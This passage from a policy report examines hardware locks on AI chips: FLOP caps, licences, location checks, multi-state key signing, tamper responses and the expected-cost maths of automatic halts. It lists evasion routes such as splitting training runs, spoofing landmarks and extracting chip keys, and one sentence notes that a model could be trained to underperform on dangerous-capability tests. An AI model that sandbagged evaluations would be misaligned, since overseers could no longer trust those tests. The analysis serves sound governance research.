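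The paper's example is a 10^26 FLOP limit with a three-month delay. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting (the paper counts ten waits and gets 30 months). The delay would slow a cheat, but it would also slow an honest developer who wanted to train on last month's news. A developer whose training data came from another AI model could not get the auditor's statement.

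The guarantee processor also needs a reliable measure of how much computing its own chip has done. It could use the chip's performance counters, read the instructions sent to the chip, or estimate the amount from power use. As a check, it could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match the speed of one of the 192 main processing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so it would need about half a per cent of the chip's computing power.

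In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues build on this method by proposing "tamper-proof FLOP caps". An international body or a group of trusted states would set the limits, certify the hardware and authorise firmware updates. They warn that a developer could evade a cap on individual chips by splitting a large run into many small ones. Logs that travel with the data are meant to prevent this, but they work only while the data stays on flexHEG devices, so the proposal also includes safeguards such as physical inspections and limits on cluster size.

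### Rules for everyone and action against one owner

A training limit in a shared ruleset applies to every device running that ruleset, without anyone having to name an offender. Discretionary enforcement targets a particular device or owner, usually because of something the chip cannot detect, such as a failed audit. The simplest example is withholding an operating licence.

A shared rule is harder to abuse because an authority that wanted to hurt one company would have to restrict everyone else too. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a group of states with enough votes could still target a single country by passing a ruleset that slowed one type of chip, or one AI model, used mainly by that country.

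Publishing the rules would at least make this visible. In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Davidad required that owners be able to trust the hardware to restrict their work only under openly disclosed policies, with the authority having no "secret lever" for shutting down their chips.

Discretionary enforcement can sometimes be narrower than a general rule. Suppose a government reports that 2,000 of its chips have gone missing, and other countries suspect that it has moved them to a secret data centre. If the chips need licences, the authority can refuse to renew the licences for those 2,000 without affecting any others. A general rule could not single out the missing chips, because nothing in their calculations would distinguish them.

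### Ways to limit the authority

With a binding commitment, the owner chooses the rule. A company might commit its chips to training nothing above 10^26 FLOP for six months, on condition that its competitors did the same. The guarantee processors would enforce the commitment, competitors could verify it, and even the owner could not cancel it early. No outside authority could use the device to impose or extend such a rule, although a government could still pressure the owner to agree to one.

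One difficulty is that somebody has to commit their chips first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the parties take turns, each committing a few more chips at a time. They could also promise to renew their commitments well before the end date, so that the others would have some warning if a competitor planned to drop out.

A baseline ruleset limits the power an authority gains from being able to refuse a licence or let the rules expire. In either case, the chip would keep working for a set of uses that nobody can revoke. The designers propose two kinds of permitted use and compare the protection to a bill of rights.

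The first exemption is for small clusters. A device would run anything if it could confirm that it belonged to a small group of chips with only a slow connection to the outside. A university department with 16 chips could keep using them even if the authority disapproved of the department. But somebody could join many exempt clusters into a large one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites research from Google DeepMind that cut the connection speed needed for distributed training about a hundredfold with little loss of performance. A stricter speed limit would make joining clusters harder, but would also hinder ordinary users who needed to move data in and out.

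The other exemption is for workloads that authorities have approved in advance. They might sign a model, together with its safeguards, as safe to run. A hospital using that model would then need no licence, and no authority could interrupt it. If most popular models had such approval, most chips that served users could run without a licence, and only developers would need one. If authorities mistakenly refused a licence, research would be held up but existing services would keep running. But approval would be permanent, even if someone later found a dangerous use for the model.

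A baseline ruleset would be hard to get right because nobody could force owners to install a corrected version, so any loophole would last as long as the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that a generous baseline would leave little to govern, while a very strict one would protect hardly anyone. They expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult for early flexHEG devices, though later ones might have it. The first devices would therefore lack one of the strongest protections against a wrongful halt.

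Davidad also wanted updates that could permanently rule out certain kinds of future rule. The three-part report casts doubt on this too, because it would require defining terms such as "kill switch" precisely enough for a computer to recognise one, and putting the definition in firmware that nobody could ever change.

Letting owners decline updates would be easier. They would then accept only changes that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. An authority could not add abusive rules later, but it also could not respond to a new danger or make owners fix a security flaw.

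### Location locks

A location lock would stop a chip from running unless it could show that it was in a permitted area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found methods based on signal delay the most promising. GPS is less suitable because, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, attackers can fake its signals and data centre walls often block the real ones.

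The delay method uses trusted reference servers, or landmarks, at known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the landmark measures how long this took. According to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a signal in optical fibre covers at most about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, and the chip is at most

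5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The limit assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over a radio link within the same 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

The test shows only that a chip is somewhere within a circle around the landmark. A 1,000-kilometre circle around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so telling these cities apart would require closer landmarks and shorter delays. Honest owners could also fail the test. If a chip was 700 kilometres away but its reply took a roundabout route and arrived after 12 milliseconds, the delay would show only that the chip was within 1,200 kilometres, and the chip would stop under a 1,000-kilometre rule.

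The method also depends on knowing which chip replied. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, put the key in another device near the landmark, and move the chip abroad. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognised up to 100 per cent of the chips.

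If the chip measures the delay itself, the owner can attack the measurement by setting up false landmarks nearby. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this attack and proposes authenticating the landmarks' messages as a remedy.

A location lock restricts where chips can operate, but it also gives whoever runs the landmarks the power to disable them. If a chip's messages to a landmark identify it, the operator can shut it down by not answering. Anonymous messages would prevent this kind of targeting, but an operator could refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself. Letting chips use landmarks run by several states would be a better safeguard, because all of those states would have to stop answering a chip to disable it. Chips would also keep working if one landmark broke down.

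Davidad suggested satellites that continuously broadcast signed signals, which a chip could receive without sending anything back. An operator could not easily single out one owner, because everyone would receive the same broadcast. However, the signature would not stop an owner from receiving the signal in a permitted country and forwarding it elsewhere. Forwarding would add a delay, which the chip could detect only if it had a very accurate clock that the owner could not adjust.

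### Whether shared signing prevents abuse

Enforcement normally takes a lot of work, and this protects people from governments. A government that wants to close a hundred data centres has to send officials, some of whom may object, and it may have to defend itself in court. With flexHEG, it might only have to change a rule or withhold a signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices.

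The designers' main reply is that several states should have to sign each new ruleset. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of major states or blocs must all approve it. This is a safeguard against new restrictions because any member can block them, but it also means that the member least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be.

The same requirement has the opposite effect when chips need renewed permission to keep running. If all the states have to sign each renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by not signing. The chips would stop on the same day whether that state had refused, lost its key or suffered a network failure.

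Suppose three states hold keys, and each has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being unable to sign when a renewal is due. The chance that the renewal fails then depends heavily on how many signatures are required.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | States that must refuse or go silent to stop them | Chance of an accidental stop at each renewal | What one state can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
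| Any one of three | Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep chips running against the others' wishes |
| Any two of three | Two | About 1 in 3,400 | Neither stop chips nor keep them running |
| All three | One | About 1 in 34 | Stop all the chips |

The calculation assumes that the states fail independently. A war or a large cyberattack could silence several at once, which would make an accidental stop more likely.

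Aarne and Petrie recognise the problem and propose separate thresholds. A new ruleset would need every signature, but a smaller number could extend the old one, so the chips would carry on under the existing rules if negotiations broke down. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of those states would have to agree before anyone could disable an owner's chips. This protects owners well, but a developer with one friendly government could always get a licence.

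A low threshold for extensions also makes cheating easier. One state could agree to stricter rules in public, secretly sign an extension of the old rules, and use them in its own data centres. Chips running on that extension could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. If two of the three states had to sign an extension, no state could do this alone, but two could threaten to let the rules expire unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie describe an even worse case, in which a state finds a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign anything for everyone else's.

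The lifetime of a ruleset, like the validity period of a licence, determines how quickly an authority can act against an unwilling owner. Davidad wanted authorities to be able to change the rules about every ten minutes in an emergency. That would require ten-minute lifetimes, so the chips would also stop within ten minutes if the signer stopped sending rulesets or an antenna broke.

Three-month lifetimes would leave time to repair a fault or settle a dispute, but an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. A limit already in the ruleset would take effect immediately, whatever the lifetime. Fast enforcement is therefore much safer for rules that states agree on in advance than for rules they invent during a crisis.

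### Audited licences and devices that only verify

Outsiders could also address the worry about abuse by auditing how an authority uses its powers. Anyone can confirm that the authority issued a licence by checking the signature, but it is much harder to prove that it did not issue one. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require evidence from every device that holds a copy of the authority's private key.

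Aarne and Petrie also suggest a way to catch secret extensions, although they leave the details to further research. The keys could sit inside guarantee processors that give everything they sign a serial number. Auditing the serial numbers could expose an authority that favoured its allies, but it could not restart a company's chips, and an authority that did not mind the publicity could keep refusing extensions.

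The remaining reply is to have the device verify compliance without enforcing it. The device would produce signed proof that its owner had followed the rules, and people would decide what to do if the proof was bad or missing. The designers argue that this would give governments no new coercive power.

Their argument holds for a device that cannot block work. But the standard flexHEG design includes an interlock that can block work, and its software can be updated. A government could later pass a law requiring owners to install a ruleset that used the interlock. Voluntary updates would make this harder, because the government would have to force each owner to comply rather than wait for the old software to expire.

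Verification alone also wouldn't enforce rules automatically. A smuggler could move the chips out of reach and stop sending proof, and the chips would still work. Still, Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement between major states would often be more stable if it were based on verification, because if one side cheated, the other could respond immediately without first breaking the locks on its own chips.

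### What a chip cannot detect

A guarantee processor can check only what is in the computation. A model's calculations could be the same whether someone wants to find security flaws in a program to repair them or to use them in an attack. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a chip might be unable to detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

A developer could also exceed a limit without any single log showing it, by training several specialist models that each stay below the limit and adding a simple program that sends each question to the right one. Each log would be correct, but the combined system would contain more training than the rule was meant to allow. Specialists that cannot exchange much information should perform worse than one large model. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit somewhat lower to compensate,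 although this would also stop some harmless projects.

More complicated rules would depend on tests. A ruleset might pause training until a model had passed a safety evaluation. This works only if the test measures what it should, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. The designers call this a very difficult open problem. A rule that tried to recognise forbidden work from general patterns, such as power use and network traffic, would sometimes stop permitted work, and the owner might have to reveal trade secrets to prove that the work was allowed.

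These blind spots changed the proposal. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected local checks to remove the need for central registers of chips, location tracking and even human inspections. A year later the three-part report judged this infeasible, at least for early devices. Authorities would need some information from owners about what their chips were doing. They would also need to inspect chips occasionally for tampering, and inspectors would need a register to find them.

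### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have built parts of this system, mostly those that monitor chips. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of delay-based location checks on NVIDIA's H100. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, NVIDIA has also developed software that estimates which country a chip is in from delays in its communication with the company's servers. Neither location system stops a chip from working if it is in the wrong place.

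*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) moves the monitoring off the chips to the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. This avoids modifying every chip, but a monitor on that link cannot block a particular operation inside the cluster because it does not sit between the individual chips. El-Hadedy's gate is closer to an enforcing interlock because it blocked altered jobs, but it did not add up the FLOP used to produce a result.

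Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that developing a reliable way to describe and check the chips' calculations would take about 24 more. If the parts could be added to existing hardware, deployment might follow in two to four years. If chipmakers had to build them into new chips, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development.

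The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. The goal is a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions, which chipmakers would then have to turn into a product.

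## Analysis of which automatic responses can be undone

### From an alert to a destroyed chip

Most existing prototypes only monitor chips, so a mistake wastes little more than the time people spend investigating it. A mistake by a chip that can act on its own does more harm, partly because someone then has to get the chip working again. The table ranks six responses from easiest to hardest to undo.

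| Response | What the chip needs to recover | What the owner may lose for good | Proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert to people | Nothing | Some privacy | NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence; flexHEG devices that only verify |
| Throttling | An order to speed up, or a new licence | Time | Ma and Forzani's memory throttle; RAND's drop to 1 per cent |
| Halt with work saved | A new licence or a permitted task | Time | FlexHEG training limit |
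| Halt with work lost | A new licence and the last saved copy of the work | Time, and any work since the last save | Petrie's firmware lock; the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* |
| Erasure of keys | New keys and probably a new enclosure | Data with no other copy | Standard flexHEG response to tampering |
| Permanent destruction | Recovery is impossible | The chip, and data with no other copy | 2024 flexHEG memo; optional in the 2025 design |

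The flexHEG training limit ranks above the licence locks because it blocks one operation and leaves the chip running. The owner should therefore be able to save the work and start something permitted.

Some proposals could fit more than one row. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip with an expired licence could shut down or continue at reduced capacity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), propose firmware that could make a chip "render itself inoperable" after an unauthorised move, tampering or the expiry of its licence. That could mean anything from a temporary halt to permanent damage. The same response would not suit all three triggers, because an owner who drilled into the chip's enclosure has almost certainly done something wrong, but a licence can expire during a network failure through no fault of the owner.

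Saving the work just before a halt has limited value, because developers of large models already save copies regularly. Suppose a training run on 10,000 chips saves its progress every hour. A sudden halt would destroy half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. If the halt lasted three days, the chips would also stand idle for 720,000 chip-hours, so the owner would gain far more from a quick release than from a chance to save.

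An AI chip that erases its keys may not be fully recoverable. It may still be able to compute, but it can no longer prove its identity or read data it encrypted with those keys. A manufacturer could perhaps install new keys, but would first have to check that nobody had altered the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe a device that measures a physical property of its enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in the walls, and calculates a secret key from the measurement. Cutting the mesh changes the measurement, so the device can never calculate the same key again. If the chip's firmware needs that key to start, the chip stops working. But an attacker with an unencrypted copy of the firmware could restart every chip of that type, and one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

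### Why designers reserve destruction for tampering

The enclosure example shows why some designers want a response that nobody can undo. If an owner can repair a chip after a false alarm, a skilled attacker who has the chip may be able to repair it after a real one.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) took this reasoning furthest. It required that any bypass of the chip's checks leave the device permanently inoperable. One suggested method was nanothermite, a material that burns quickly and at great heat. The memo also suggested a circuit that would need electricity to hold back the ignition, so that a loss of power would destroy the chip. This would stop an attacker from disconnecting the battery and then opening the enclosure. But an honest owner could lose a chip because a battery went flat in a warehouse, so the memo suggested powering devices during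 shipping, much as refrigerated lorries keep food cold.

In an interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) kept permanent disablement but looked for safer ways to do it. They suggested spreading thousands or millions of one-time memory bits through the chip. Once a capacitor had set these bits, circuits such as multipliers would no longer work. The design would still disable the chip if its battery failed, but the report required a tolerable rate of false alarms and protection against anyone maliciously triggering the response on many chips at once. For breaches of the rules themselves, it called for non-destructive control.

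In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* made destruction an optional addition to erasing the device's keys. A hostile authority could halt thousands of chips by withholding licences, but to destroy them it would have to send people to tamper with each enclosure, because the design isolates the tamper response from remote commands.

Isolation does not prevent accidents. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once in 10,000 years, an operator with 100,000 separately enclosed chips would still get about ten false alarms a year. These would mean ten repairs if the response were reversible, but ten lost chips if it were destructive, or $300,000 a year at $30,000 per chip. These figures are invented and assume that the alarms are unrelated, but Petrie and Aarne suggest sensors for temperature and sudden temperature changes, so a cooling failure might set off many enclosures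 together.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the lock's purpose. Petrie and Aarne think that verification needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, because inspectors can find the damage and governments can respond. Enforcing a promise about future use requires more, because an owner who no longer fears discovery could break the lock and keep using the chips, which destruction is meant to prevent. Research on destruction is active. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas discussed nanothermite layers and microscopic pyrotechnic devices, and presented reliable destruction as a critical part of flexHEG.

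Some attacks allow a milder response. Attackers sometimes briefly disturb a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests detectors that would reset a security block's allowance to zero when they sense such an attack. The block would then need a new licence but would not be permanently damaged. An attacker could keep trying, but every detected attempt would use up a licence, and the authoriser might notice the repeated requests.

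### How a lost key makes a halt permanent

A halt is reversible only while someone can issue a new licence. Petrie's security blocks check each licence against a public key built into the chip's circuits. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the matching private key, nobody could sign another valid licence. The chips would use up their remaining allowances and then stop for good, although every circuit still worked. If licences lasted a week, every chip that depended on the key could stop within about a week.

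Petrie's countermeasures are encrypted backups in several places, certified security hardware to hold the keys, and strict control over who can access the keys. But each backup gives thieves another target, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences.

Suppose an authoriser keeps keys at five sites, and each site has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing its key and a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen. If every site holds a copy of the same key, the chance of losing all five copies is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that thieves get at least one is about 1 in 20. If each site instead holds a separate key, and a licence needs signatures from any three, the chance that thieves get enough keys to issue licences falls to about 1 in 100,000. But the chance of losing too many keys to issue licences rises to the same figure. The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently,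 which a war could easily make false.

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all. This would also limit the damage from a lost key.

Replacing the firmware could also restore a chip halted by the firmware lock. The lock's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could sign a new version containing a different key. A halted chip would still run its start-up checks and could probably load the new version. But the manufacturer, or anyone who stole its signing key, could also use this method to replace the authoriser without permission. An unchangeable public key would be safer against such a takeover but would leave no remedy if the private key were lost.

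FlexHEG devices could recover from the loss of some keys, because the remaining signers could approve an update that replaced the missing ones. If five states held keys and any three could approve an update, the system could survive the loss of two keys. After a third loss, nobody could renew the rules or change the list of signers. The devices would then stop when their current ruleset expired, unless they had a baseline ruleset to fall back on.

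An authority can also disappear while its keys remain intact. If a treaty collapsed and its members stopped issuing licences, owners would be no better off than if someone had destroyed the keys. A halt is therefore reversible only if an authority still exists, has its keys and is willing to use them.

### What restarting a chip cannot undo

A new licence can return a chip to full speed, but it does not undo the effects of the days the chip stood idle. If the halt interrupted a hospital's diagnostic service, some patients may have waited longer for treatment. If it delayed a company's new model, a competitor may have released one first and signed up the customers. Compensation could make up for some of this, though a court might struggle to value a lost lead.

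A wrongful halt could also lead buyers to look for chips without locks and a government to start making its own. These reactions could outlast the halt by years and leave the authority with fewer chips it could stop.

International law draws a similar distinction between resuming an obligation and undoing the harm from its suspension. A countermeasure is a step that would normally break a state's obligations to another state, but that the law permits in response to the other's earlier breach. Article 49(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires states, as far as possible, to take countermeasures in a way that will "permit the resumption of performance of the obligations in question". *Countermeasures*, which reproduces the commission's commentary and later rulings, explains that states should choose reversible measures where they can, but that this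 duty is not absolute. A state that suspends a trade agreement can later restore it, but a company that went bankrupt in the meantime may not recover. In a draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) said that some collateral damage might be irreversible even if a state could resume its obligation. The final version omits that sentence but still accepts that states cannot always reverse every effect.

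A reversible countermeasure can still be unlawful if it is disproportionate. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube after Hungary had broken a treaty between them. The court found the diversion disproportionate, so it did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible. By the same reasoning, an authority could not justify stopping a million chips over one small violation merely by saying it could restart them.

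The commission also found that a state that takes countermeasures because it mistakenly believes another has broken the law may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. A state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures. A chip that halts automatically gives its owner no chance to comply or negotiate first, although designers could have it warn the owner at, say, 90 per cent of the limit.

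The law of countermeasures is only a comparison here. It governs relations between states, so it would not cover a regulator that halted a company's chips in its own country. States also would not normally need it to justify a halt that their own treaty allowed.

### When to act before a person has checked

The case for acting quickly is that an authority can lift a wrongful halt but cannot undo the training of a dangerous model. The owner could delete the model, but its weights are data that can be copied, so outsiders would find it hard to confirm that no copy remained. Petrie and colleagues argue that some violations could have consequences so far-reaching that nobody could recover from them or punish those responsible.

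The asymmetry is not enough to justify stopping chips on every alarm, including those very unlikely to be true. A finished model does no harm while it sits unused on a secure computer, and locks on other chips might still prevent people from running it. A halt can also do permanent harm, as the hospital example shows.

An authority can calculate when to act before people have reviewed the case. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, D the harm that the authority averts by acting at once instead of waiting for the review, and C the harm that a wrongful halt causes.

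If the authority waits and the alarm is true, it suffers the harm D. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × D. If it acts and the alarm is false, it causes the cost C, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C. Acting first is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C.

D is the harm that an automatic halt would prevent compared with waiting for people to review the alarm, so it can be much smaller than the total harm a dangerous model could do. Suppose the review takes one day. If a forbidden training run needs another 20 days, people can still stop it well before it finishes, and D is small. If the run needs only six more hours, the model will be complete before they decide, and D is close to the total harm. D is also smaller if the halt might not work. If the owner has a 50 per cent chance of continuing on unlocked chips, D falls by about half.

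False alarms can dominate the result even when a test is very accurate. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 sites every day, and the test wrongly raises an alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. That produces one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If the test also catches one real violation in the year, only 1 alarm in 366 is true, so p is about 0.27 per cent. The condition becomes

D > 365 × C.

If a wrongful halt costs $1 million, acting first is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $365 million of harm in the one true case. A better test would lower this threshold considerably.

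| False alarm rate per test | False alarms a year | D must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 3,650 | 3,650 × C |
| 0.1 per cent | 365 | 365 × C |
| 0.01 per cent | About 37 | About 37 × C |
| 0.001 per cent | About 4 | About 4 × C |

The table assumes one real violation a year. If there were one every ten years, each threshold would be ten times higher. Nobody knows how often violations would occur, because no such rule is in force on locked chips.

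The authority could require two different tests to agree before a chip acted. If each had a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in a million checks, or about once every three years across all 1,000 sites. But two tests often share a cause of error, such as an unusual but permitted job that looks suspicious to both. Requiring agreement also lets more violations through. If each test independently caught 90 per cent of violations, both would catch only 81 per cent.

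With a licence lock, the chip cannot tell a refused renewal from a forgotten application or a network failure. If most missed renewals had innocent causes, p would be low even though the chip had correctly detected that it had no licence.

### Making wrongful halts cheaper

An authority that cannot improve its test can still reduce C. The cost of a wrongful halt depends roughly on how much capacity the owner loses and for how long. Suppose stopping a site costs its owner $100,000 an hour, slowing it to half speed costs half as much, and the false alarm rate is again 0.1 per cent.

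| Response to a false alarm | C | D must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full halt for 24 hours | $2.4 million | $876 million |
| Half speed for 24 hours | $1.2 million | $438 million |
| Full halt for 2 hours | $200,000 | $73 million |
| Half speed for 2 hours | $100,000 | $36.5 million |

Throttling is less helpful than the table suggests, because it may also lower D. A forbidden run still makes progress at half speed. If slowing the chips halves both the loss to an innocent owner and the harm averted, the authority is no better off. Throttling improves the balance only if it hinders the suspected work more than everything else. Examples would be a throttle that slowed training but let a site keep answering customers, or one that kept an emergency service running at low speed.

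Shorter halts have an advantage if people can review the alarm in time. One way to guarantee a short halt is automatic release, where the chip restarts after a fixed period unless a person confirms the halt. This reverses the default in Petrie's designs, where a chip without a licence stays off until somebody supplies one. A chip with automatic release would restart even if the authority could no longer act.

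A guilty owner could exploit the same rule. An owner who knew that chips restarted after two hours could flood the reviewers with other alarms or block the message confirming the halt. The authority would need to set a release period longer than a review would realistically take and limit how often chips could release themselves.

A small emergency allowance could provide such a limit. Suppose each chip could run for one extra day without a licence, and could do so only once until the authoriser renewed the allowance. For 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the extra work would be

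10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations.

That is about 3.5 per cent of a 10^25 limit. An authority could allow for it by setting the original limit slightly lower. Honest owners would have a day to repair a network connection, while a cheat would gain very little unless the forbidden run was almost complete. The chip would need secure permanent memory to record that it had used the allowance, or the owner could get another by restarting the chip.

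An appeal can deal with cases that a timer cannot, such as a wrongful halt that an authority has deliberately confirmed. For an appeal to work quickly, the owner needs evidence, such as signed records of what the chips were doing, and the appeals body needs the power to restart the chips. If only the original authoriser can sign licences, it can ignore the appeals body's decision. The appeals body could hold its own key for issuing short-term licences, but this would add another key that could be stolen.

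The number of appeals seems manageable if the false alarm rate is low. If there were 365 false alarms a year and each took two days to review, reviewers would have 730 days of work a year, enough for between three and four full-time jobs. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the work would require more than 30 people. A backlog would lengthen the halts and increase C.

Compensation would help an owner whose chips were wrongly halted, but it would mostly shift the cost to the authority rather than eliminate it. That could still be useful, because it would give the authority a reason to avoid mistakes.

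### Why cheap halts may become too common

Lowering C makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, so cheaper halts could lead to many more of them. In the example above, 365 wrongful halts at $2.4 million each cost owners $876 million a year. Suppose the authority switches to a two-hour slowdown that costs $100,000, and then adds less reliable triggers because mistakes now seem minor. If false alarms rise from one a day to 30 a day, the yearly cost is

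30 × 365 × $100,000 ≈ $1.1 billion.

Each mistake harms owners much less than before, but there are so many more mistakes that the total harm is greater. The added harm might be justified if the extra triggers also caught more real violations. The authority could find out only by counting both the mistakes and the real violations caught.

An authority might have little reason to count harms carefully. The inequality includes harms to everyone, but the authority may consider only harms to itself. A wrongful halt could cost an owner $100,000 and the authority almost nothing. An official who failed to stop a dangerous model would probably face much more criticism than one who slowed a harmless project for an afternoon.

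Small interruptions can also add up. A two-hour halt every day would take away about 8 per cent of a company's computing time. If such halts affected one company more than its rivals, that company could fall permanently behind even though no single halt was serious enough to appeal.

A yearly limit on automatic halts could prevent this. The authority might be allowed 48 hours of them at each site, after which only a person could order another. Daily two-hour halts would reach that limit in 24 days. But an owner could deliberately set off false alarms until the limit was reached and then begin a forbidden run, so reviewers would still have to check that site's alarms quickly after the automatic halts ended.

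## Calculations and models of how fast enforcement must be

### The computation done before a halt

A limit that a chip checks itself takes effect before anyone breaks it, whereas an owner who is refused a licence renewal can keep computing until the current licence runs out.

How much an owner can do in that time depends on the number of chips, their speed and the validity period. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. In a day they perform

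100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The worst case for the authority is that every chip loaded a new licence just before the refusal.

| Validity period | FLOP after a refusal, if all chips have just renewed | FLOP after a refusal, if renewals are staggered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
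| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

Staggering expiry dates halves the totals because the average chip is halfway through its licence when renewal is refused. It also prevents an owner from starting a forbidden run on a day when every licence is fresh. If the licensing office broke down, monthly licences would run out on only about a thirtieth of the chips each day, so honest owners would have some warning before the whole site stopped.

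Recent AI models show what a month of computing can produce. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. These include models that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

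A monthly licence could therefore permit a whole training run. The owner of 100,000 chips could renew every licence, begin a forbidden run the same day, and finish a model of this size before the chips stopped, even if the authority found out within the hour. With staggered renewals, the owner could still do half the work, which might be enough for one of the smaller models. Some models probably need more computation. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them. The same 100,000 chips could do that much on a 90-day licence.

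Owners with fewer chips could safely have longer licences. The next table gives the longest validity period that would keep the computation done after a refusal below 10^25 FLOP, again assuming that all the chips have just renewed their licences.

| Chips | Longest validity period |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 hours |

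An authority using such a scale would have to watch for owners pooling their chips. A hundred companies with 1,000 chips each could together run a 100,000-chip project on nine-month licences.

### Why honest owners need longer licences

Petrie recommended licences that last for days because networks fail. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using that time to restore contact by satellite link, or even by carrying storage devices to the site.

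A simple model with invented figures illustrates how much protection a few days would give. Suppose 100 sites each lose contact with the authoriser twice a year, for an average of 12 hours each time. Short outages are more common than long ones, and the share lasting longer than t hours is e^(−t/12). Each site renews its licence constantly, so it has a full licence in reserve when an outage begins.

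| Validity period | Outages a year that stop a site | FLOP that 100,000 chips can perform after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 184 of 200 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | 27 of 200 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 days | About one every two years | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 7 days | About one every 6,000 years | 2.4 × 10^25 |

In this model, a three-day licence prevents nearly all wrongful halts from network failures, and a longer one mostly gives cheats more time. The last row is too optimistic, because a war or a damaged undersea cable could cut a site off for weeks, and such events happen more often than once in 6,000 years. But the table suggests that the best validity period for a large site is probably days rather than hours or months.

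Any running time left to an honest owner after a missed renewal is also available to a cheat. Throttling the chips could partly address this by limiting how much computing a cheat could do in that time. If each chip ran at full speed for one day after a missed renewal and then at a tenth of its speed for another 29, the 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 13 per cent of what a monthly licence allows. The operator would have a month to restore contact, with essential services running slowly after the first day.

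### What automating the decision adds

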